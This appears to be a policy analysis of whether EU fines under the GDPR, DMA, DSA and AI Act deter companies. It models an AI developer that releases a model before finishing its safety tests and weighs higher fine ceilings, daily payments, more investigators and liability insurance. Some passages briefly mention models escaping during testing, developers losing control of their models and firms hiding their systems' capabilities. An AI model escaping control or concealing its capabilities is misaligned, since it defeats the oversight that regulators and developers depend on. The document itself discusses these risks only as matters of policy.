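Apple presented a new fee structure on 26 June 2025, the day its 60-day deadline under the DMA expired. This timing suggests that the threat of daily payments influenced Apple more than the €500 million fine it already owed, since the fine alone gave it no particular reason to wait until the last day. Jackson, in *Apple Faces New Penalties as EU Publishes Full Antitrust Decision*, quotes Apple as promising to keep talking to the Commission while it appealed.

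The order and the threat led Apple to revise its terms, but the new terms did not take effect until August 2026. Apple kept charging developers for much of what the Commission had said should be free.

### Compliance before a fine, or without one

When the Commission imposed its DMA fines on Google, it noted that Google was already testing new ways to show shopping, hotel and flight results and had changed its Play store terms. But Google had kept its March 2024 measures on Search in force for 28 months, through ten meetings and the preliminary findings, and started testing changes only when a decision was approaching.

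A Luxembourg judge suspended the CNPD's order, including the daily penalty, in December 2021, and Amazon never had to pay. By the time of a court hearing in January 2026, Amazon was nevertheless asking users for consent before targeting advertising at them, and both sides agreed that it now followed the rules.

The CNPD (2026) credits its own action with this result. It probably deserves some of the credit, since it had identified the breach and the order would have come back into force if Amazon had eventually lost in court. But Amazon had other reasons to change, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the fine. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Meta, that a company could not normally justify personalised advertising without consent. From March 2024, the DMA also required Amazon, as a gatekeeper, to obtain consent for combining personal data.

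### Studies of the GDPR's effects

*The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms* (Ford and colleagues, 2023) examined 25 announcements of GDPR fines on listed, mostly European companies. It used an event study, which compares a share's actual return around an announcement with the return expected from movements in the wider market. On average, the companies lost about 1 percent of their market value within three days, and in almost all cases the loss was far larger than the fine.

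If this result holds more widely, the announcement of a fine can hurt shareholders more than the payment does. But 25 events are a small sample, and an event study cannot separate the effect of the fine from that of other news in the same announcement. Investors may have been reacting to an order to change a profitable practice, or to the details of a security failure. The average is also a poor guide to a single company, because a 1 percent reaction could easily disappear among a volatile share's normal price movements.

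In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and counted the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, with which each site shared its visitors' data. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the number fell by 15 percent for EU users. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of the year, but the drop in advertising services, the category that regulators scrutinised most closely, persisted.

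The websites made these cuts before any authority had imposed a large GDPR fine, so they were presumably reacting to the new duties and the possibility of punishment. The rebound is consistent with companies becoming less cautious once they saw little enforcement, although some sites may have found lawful ways to bring the services back.

*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) analyses the privacy policies of a large sample of German companies. The GDPR requires these policies to contain certain information and to be easy to understand. Companies added the information, which an authority can check quickly, but overall their policies did not become more readable. Policies were more readable where the regional data protection authority had a larger budget. Other differences between regions may contribute to this correlation, but it suggests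 that an authority's capacity to investigate matters even when the maximum fine is the same everywhere.

None of these studies compares the later compliance of fined companies with that of similar companies that were not fined. Such a comparison would be difficult because regulators do not choose their targets at random, and a company under investigation often changes its conduct before the decision, as Meta and Google did.

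## Whether fines of this size deter

There is little direct evidence on how companies behave after a fine, so economists usually start from a model of the decision to break the law. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats that decision as a choice like any other. The expected value of an offence to the offender is:

p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

An offender breaks the law if the expected value of doing so is greater than the value of obeying. That expected value depends on the income from the offence, the size of the fine, the probability of having to pay it, and how much the offender values a given sum.

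A company that weighs only money, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, values every dollar equally. If G is the extra amount it earns by breaking the law, the fine deters it when:

p × F > G

For example, a 30 percent chance of a $100 million fine costs the company $30 million on average. That is enough to deter a breach worth $20 million but not one worth $40 million.

The ceiling, C, limits the fine, F. If a company's gain from a breach, G, exceeds p × C, where p is the probability of being fined, no lawful fine is large enough to deter it, and the Commission can deter the breach only by raising p above G/C. If G is larger than C, the breach is not deterred even when a fine is certain.

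Becker's model also explains why a ceiling matters most to an authority with few staff. Investigations cost money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. An authority facing risk-neutral offenders could therefore investigate half as often, double the fines and deter just as well for less. A ceiling limits how far it can raise fines to make up for fewer investigations. Becker adds that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the penalty is harsh, which is another limit.

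For an EU fine, p is the chance that the Commission discovers the breach, proves it, decides to fine the company and then wins in court. Langus, Motta and Aguzzoni (2010), in *The effect of EU antitrust investigations and fines on a firm's valuation*, calculated that the Commission's antitrust decisions survived in 54 percent of cases from 1979 to 1997 and 70 percent from 1998 to 2004, counting a fine that the court cut by more than half as a defeat. At the 70 percent rate, a company that estimates its chance of being fined at 43 percent has about a 30 percent chance of a fine that lasts.

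### A model released early

Suppose a developer should spend 60 days on further safety tests before it releases a new model, but releases the model immediately. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The developer's turnover in the preceding year was $50 billion, roughly what Anthropic is likely to report for 2026, so its 3 percent ceiling is $1.5 billion.
- Each day of earlier release adds $20 million to its profit, or $1.2 billion over 60 days.
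- It has a 30 percent chance of receiving a fine that survives in court.
- It faces one ceiling for one breach, and the breach has no other consequences.

If the Commission fined at the ceiling, the break-even gain would be 0.3 × $1.5 billion, or $450 million. The developer earns that much in 22.5 days, so the fine would deter it from skipping two weeks of tests but not 60 days. Deterring a 60-day shortcut would take either a $4 billion fine, which is 8 percent of turnover, or an 80 percent chance of the current maximum fine.

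| Ceiling and use | Amount owed if fined | Break-even gain | Days of delay it outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, used in full | $1.5 billion | $450 million | 22.5 |
| 6 percent, used in full | $3 billion | $900 million | 45 |
| 3 percent, a tenth used | $150 million | $45 million | 2.25 |
| 6 percent, a tenth used | $300 million | $90 million | 4.5 |
| 3 percent, used in full, plus 90 days of daily payments at the DSA's maximum rate | $2.1 billion | $635 million | 32 |

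The share of the ceiling that the Commission uses matters much more than the ceiling itself. DSA fines so far have used about a tenth of the ceiling, while the DMA fines used little more than 1 percent. At that level, the fine would outweigh about seven hours of delay. Doubling the ceiling has no effect unless the Commission's fines rise with it, and the Commission could get the same result today by using a fifth of the current ceiling instead of a tenth.

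The row with daily payments is hypothetical, because the Commission apparently cannot impose them on model providers. It also applies only to a developer that expects to disobey an order for 90 days. A developer that would obey at once would owe no daily payments, so its break-even gain would stay at $450 million.

Daily payments are better at enforcing an order the Commission has already made. At the maximum rate, this developer would owe about $6.8 million a day. An order to take the model off the EU market would affect only EU sales. If a fifth of the extra profit came from the EU, the developer would gain $4 million a day by disobeying, which is less than it would owe.

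The $20 million a day is the least certain figure in the example. At $5 million a day, 60 days would be worth $300 million, and a 30 percent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter the company.

### Why 3 percent may be too low

The example leaves out what a developer gains by getting ahead of its rivals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Investors may also value a lead far more than the profit from the first weeks. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so a lead that raised its value by 0.1 percent would be worth $1.75 billion, more than the $1.5 billion ceiling.

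*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressures behind races to develop frontier AI into discounting (valuing later returns less), danger that falls on others, and competition with rivals. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share the risk of a disaster. The companies race indefinitely if the risk is low, and they find it harder to hold back if each can hide what its systems can do.

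Enforcement could also ease competitive pressure, an effect the simple formula omits. If every developer expects to be fined for skipping the tests, a company that spends 60 days on them loses less ground to rivals. A higher chance of a fine then reduces G as well as increasing p × F. The opposite happens if the Commission pursues only one developer.

Fines also take years to arrive. The DSA case against X took two years from opening to fine. *The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement* (Ocepek, 2026) cites an average of 61 months for the Commission's investigations of dominant companies between 2000 and 2017. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, an expected fine of $450 million five years away has a present value of about $280 million.

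For a growing company, however, the ceiling rises during the case. If sales grow by 10 percent a year, this roughly cancels the discount, provided the Commission sets the fine at the same share of the ceiling. Delay therefore weakens the maximum fine mainly for companies whose sales have stopped growing. The more general problem may be that the managers who approved the early release have left or sold their shares by the time the company pays.

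A fine that removes the profit from a breach can still be far too small for the harm. Ocepek summarises the standard theory, under which the expected penalty should equal the expected harm to society. If the expected harm is H and the probability of being fined is p, the fine has to be H/p. Suppose the early release had a 10 percent chance of enabling cyberattacks that cost other people $50 billion. The expected harm would be $5 billion. With a 30 percent probability of being fined, the fine would have to be almost $17 billion, a third of the developer's annual turnover.

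Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Victims can sue in principle, but EU liability law has gaps. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a podcast interview, discusses the Commission's withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive and calls from members of the European Parliament for new rules.

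Even unlimited fines would fail to deter a company that could not pay them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies that cannot fully pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care, because they cannot lose more than they own.

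*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little evidence that the major AI developers are in this position, but the fine ceiling has a similar effect on them. A developer with $100 billion in assets and a ceiling of $1.5 billion has no more to fear from a fine than one with only $1.5 billion in assets. Raising the ceiling would improve deterrence for harms between those two sums. Shavell's problem returns for a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, which is a good reason to require tests before release rather than rely on payment afterwards.

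### Why it may be enough

Complying with many of the AI Act's duties costs much less than a 60-day delay. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. A $150 million fine would deter a developer from neglecting its documentation to save $500,000 as long as the chance of paying the fine was above about 0.3 percent. The 3 percent ceiling is easily high enough to deter breaches of such duties.

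Deterrence looks less likely with the 17 percent figure. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, it would mean $170 million, although the true percentage is probably lower for a model that expensive. With a 30 percent chance of being fined, the developer would need to expect a fine of at least $567 million to be deterred, or 38 percent of the ceiling in the example. The Commission has rarely imposed fines that large relative to a group's turnover.

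Documentation can also cost a developer more than the expense of writing it. For example, a detailed summary of training data might help copyright holders sue the developer, and avoiding those lawsuits could be worth far more than €400,000.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* adds that high compliance costs and heavy penalties together encourage companies to follow the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as they can. Larger fines do little to prevent this, because a company that follows the letter of the law has not committed a breach that can be fined.

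The ceiling is a stronger deterrent than the example suggests. The AI Act's duties apply when a developer places its model on the EU market, so the developer could release the model elsewhere immediately and in the EU 60 days later. Breaking the EU rules would then gain it only the European share of the extra profit, while the ceiling would still be based on its worldwide turnover. If the European share is a fifth, the gain is $240 million, well below the $450 million break-even point.

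A developer that expected a fine near the ceiling would probably delay its European release. It would not delay the release elsewhere, so people outside the EU could still use the untested model to attack targets inside it. If the developer expected a fine of only a tenth of the ceiling, it would not delay even the European release.

An order to leave the EU market may worry a developer more than a fine. If the EU accounted for a fifth of a developer's $50 billion in annual sales, 55 days off that market would cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue. But companies will take this threat less seriously if they think the Commission is unwilling to cut off their customers. A Lawfare article argues that the Commission's early DSA investigations made platforms take the rules more seriously before it had fined anyone. That is plausible, but the article includes no measurements of what platforms changed.

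Customers also put some pressure on developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which companies that build on a developer's AI bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so the developer can charge more for a safer one. In this model, competition between those companies generally increases spending on safety. But customers have little reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers, as opposed to harm they suffer themselves.

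The same model predicts that audits and fines would raise spending on safety further without needing public funds. They would also make adopting AI less profitable, which might slow its spread. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement, so it cannot show how large a fine must be when the authority may miss the breach.

### Antitrust fines and share prices

The small study of GDPR fines suggested that a fall in the share price can cost shareholders more than the fine itself. Event studies of antitrust cases, in which the Commission can fine companies up to 10 percent of turnover, provide more evidence.

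Langus and colleagues studied 97 listed companies in Commission decisions from 1979 to 2005. About four fifths of their observations concerned cartels. *Dawn Raids and Their Effect on the Stock Market* (Maes, Buts and Jegers, 2023) uses 373 observations from more recent cartel cases. *The Reputational Penalties to Firms in Antitrust Investigations* (van den Broek, Kemp and colleagues, 2009) covers Dutch companies. Ocepek studied 18 companies that the Commission found to have abused a dominant position.

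| Study | Period | Event | Average fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langus and colleagues | 1979–2005 | Surprise inspection | 1.9 to 4.8 percent |
| Langus and colleagues | 1979–2005 | Commission decision | 3.6 percent |
| Maes and colleagues | 2001–2022 | Surprise inspection | 2.0 percent |
| van den Broek and colleagues | 1998–2008 | First news of an investigation | 2.3 percent |
| Ocepek | 1990–2014 | Commission decision | 1.2 to 5.6 percent, depending on the days counted |

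In their 2010 draft, Langus and colleagues estimated that an investigation cost a company 5.5 to 8.4 percent of its value, and attributed between a quarter and a third of that loss to the fine. Their final estimates, published in 2013, put the loss at 3.03 to 4.55 percent and the fine's share of it at no more than 8.9 percent.

The researchers suspected that most of the other 91 percent was profit the companies could no longer make illegally, which should not be counted as extra punishment. Suppose a cartel adds $1 billion to a company's value and the Commission ends it. The company's shares then lose $1 billion in value, which returns it to where it would have been without the cartel, and it keeps what it has already earned. Only the fine, the legal costs and any lasting damage to its reputation leave it worse off than if it had obeyed the law.

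The antitrust results may therefore apply poorly to AI developers. An order to publish a missing summary would not end a profitable scheme, so investors might hardly react. An order about an early release might come too late to remove the developer's head start. Investors could react strongly if they learned from the case that a developer had poor control of its models, but the antitrust studies do not measure that effect.

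Ocepek's results cast more doubt on whether the fines themselves deter. Over the day of the decision and the next day, shares rose by 1.3 percent in the four cases with above-average fines and fell by 2.0 percent in the other 14. The average fine on the listed companies rose from €49 million before May 2004 to €187 million afterwards, yet the two-day fall of 2.4 percent in the earlier cases disappeared in the later ones.

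Ocepek concludes that large companies may treat fines as a cost of doing business. Another possible explanation is that investors had expected worse and were relieved by the decision. The samples are too small to tell which explanation is right.

Companies that received both a fine and a specific order to change their conduct lost 8.4 percent over 11 trading days, compared with 3.7 percent for those that received only a fine. This fits the idea that orders matter more than fines, but only two companies received both.

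Repeat offences also suggest that a 10 percent ceiling does not always deter. In Langus and colleagues' sample, the chemicals company BASF took part in five infringements, and Solvay and Bayer in four each. Some of these may have overlapped in time, so the companies did not necessarily reoffend after paying a fine. The sample includes only companies that were caught, so it cannot show how many others the fines deterred.

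### Whether higher fines could backfire

A higher ceiling could discourage smaller developers from releasing models in the EU, since the fixed ceiling of €15 million can already exceed their annual turnover. Lawmakers could avoid most of this effect by raising only the ceiling set as a percentage of turnover.

Two recent models suggest that very large fines have limited value. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained model. It finds that raising fines beyond a certain level improves compliance less and less and may do more harm than good.

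*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who manipulate the information an automated system uses to classify them. To deter them, the chance of detection times the penalty must equal the gain from cheating. The model assumes that the harm of punishing an innocent person rises at an increasing rate as the penalty grows. The best penalty then balances that harm against the cost of detection and does not depend on the gain from cheating. When cheating becomes more profitable, the authority should therefore detect more of it and leave the penalty unchanged.

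Better detection can make a fine an effective deterrent only if the maximum fine is larger than the gain, because the probability of a fine cannot exceed 1. With a ceiling of $1.5 billion, deterring an early release worth $1.2 billion would require an 80 percent chance of the maximum fine. If being first were worth $5 billion, better detection alone could not make the AI Act's fine a deterrent.

Higher fines might also encourage companies to hide incidents they are supposed to report. Suppose a developer that reports a breach has a 60 percent chance of a $150 million fine, an expected cost of $90 million. If it hides the breach, the Commission has a 20 percent chance of finding out. The Commission would then have to fine concealed breaches more than $450 million for reporting to have the lower expected cost.

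In this example, the fine for concealment has to be three times the fine for a reported breach. With a single ceiling of $1.5 billion, the Commission can maintain that ratio only if it keeps fines for reported breaches below $500 million. A higher ceiling would let it fine concealment more heavily. Whatever the ceiling is, heavy fines on companies that report their own failures could encourage companies to hide them.

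### Proposals for stronger deterrence

The AI Office could hire more investigators without any change to the fine ceiling. Lawfare describes the office as significantly underresourced and cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. At an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost €24 million a year. If they raised the chance of a lasting fine from 30 to 40 percent, the break-even gain in the example would rise by $150 million for that one developer.

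The proposal has some political support. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had criticised how the Commission enforces the Act, including its response to companies that do too little to avoid losing control of their models. But more staff would not settle legal doubts, such as the one Euronews raised about whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. If a developer thought there was a 50 percent chance that the courts would apply the Act to such a case, its 30 percent risk would fall to 15 percent and the break-even gain to $225 million.

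The main argument for raising the AI Act's ceiling to the DSA's 6 percent is consistency, since a developer's failure could do at least as much damage as a platform's. Lawfare compares the ceilings but does not call for an increase. The best objection is that regulators seldom impose fines near the maximum they are already allowed. All GDPR fines from May 2018 to January 2026 came to about €7.1 billion, according to figures cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which is less than the most Alphabet could be fined for a single breach of the AI Act. A 6 percent ceiling would matter mainly for a grave breach, where the Commission might want to impose the maximum fine.

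Lawmakers could let the AI Office impose daily payments on providers of general-purpose models, as it already can for AI systems. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that in the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's formula would allow 27 times as much per day. A fixed sum like the American one is severe for a start-up but trivial for a large developer. Both versions depend on the authority being willing to impose the payments, and the Commission has mostly preferred to negotiate.

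**Fines based on gains.** Ocepek recommends setting fines in proportion to a company's size and the economic impact of the breach, and making more use of orders to change conduct. In theory, the fine should equal the gain divided by the chance of a fine, which in the example is $1.2 billion / 0.3, or $4 billion. But to calculate the gain, the Commission would have to estimate what the developer would have earned if it had waited, and every part of that estimate would be open to challenge in court.

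Sales of the product concerned are easier to measure. Under the Commission's 2006 antitrust guidelines, the basic fine can be up to 30 percent of a company's annual sales in the affected market, multiplied by the number of years the infringement lasted. If a model earned $5 billion a year in the EU, 30 percent for one year would be $1.5 billion, the same as the ceiling in the example. The Commission could adopt a similar method for the AI Act without new legislation, as long as the fines stayed within the ceiling. The method suits unlawful releases better than violations involving models used only internally, which have no sales.

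A ceiling based on compute spending would allow larger fines for developers that train powerful models before they earn much. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, so a 3 percent ceiling would have been $220 million, compared with $138 million for 3 percent of its turnover. Turnover may well be the larger base for companies with large businesses outside AI, so the law would have to apply whichever ceiling was higher.

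Compute is also harder to define than turnover. A group that owns its data centres would have to divide their cost between AI and its other services, while a developer that rents capacity has invoices showing what it spent. A ceiling based on compute would be lower for developers that train dangerous models cheaply and higher for a company that used more computing power for safety tests.

**Liability and insurance.** *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers of frontier models liable for catastrophes even if they were not at fault, following the example of nuclear power. Their liability would be capped well above what they could be expected to pay themselves, and they would have to carry insurance. This addresses Shavell's problem, because the insurer would cover losses the developer could not and would have a financial reason to check the developer's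 safety practices. It would work less well when several companies' AI agents cause harm together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers developers unlikely to be held liable for various harms of this kind under existing rules, because it is so hard to establish who caused them.
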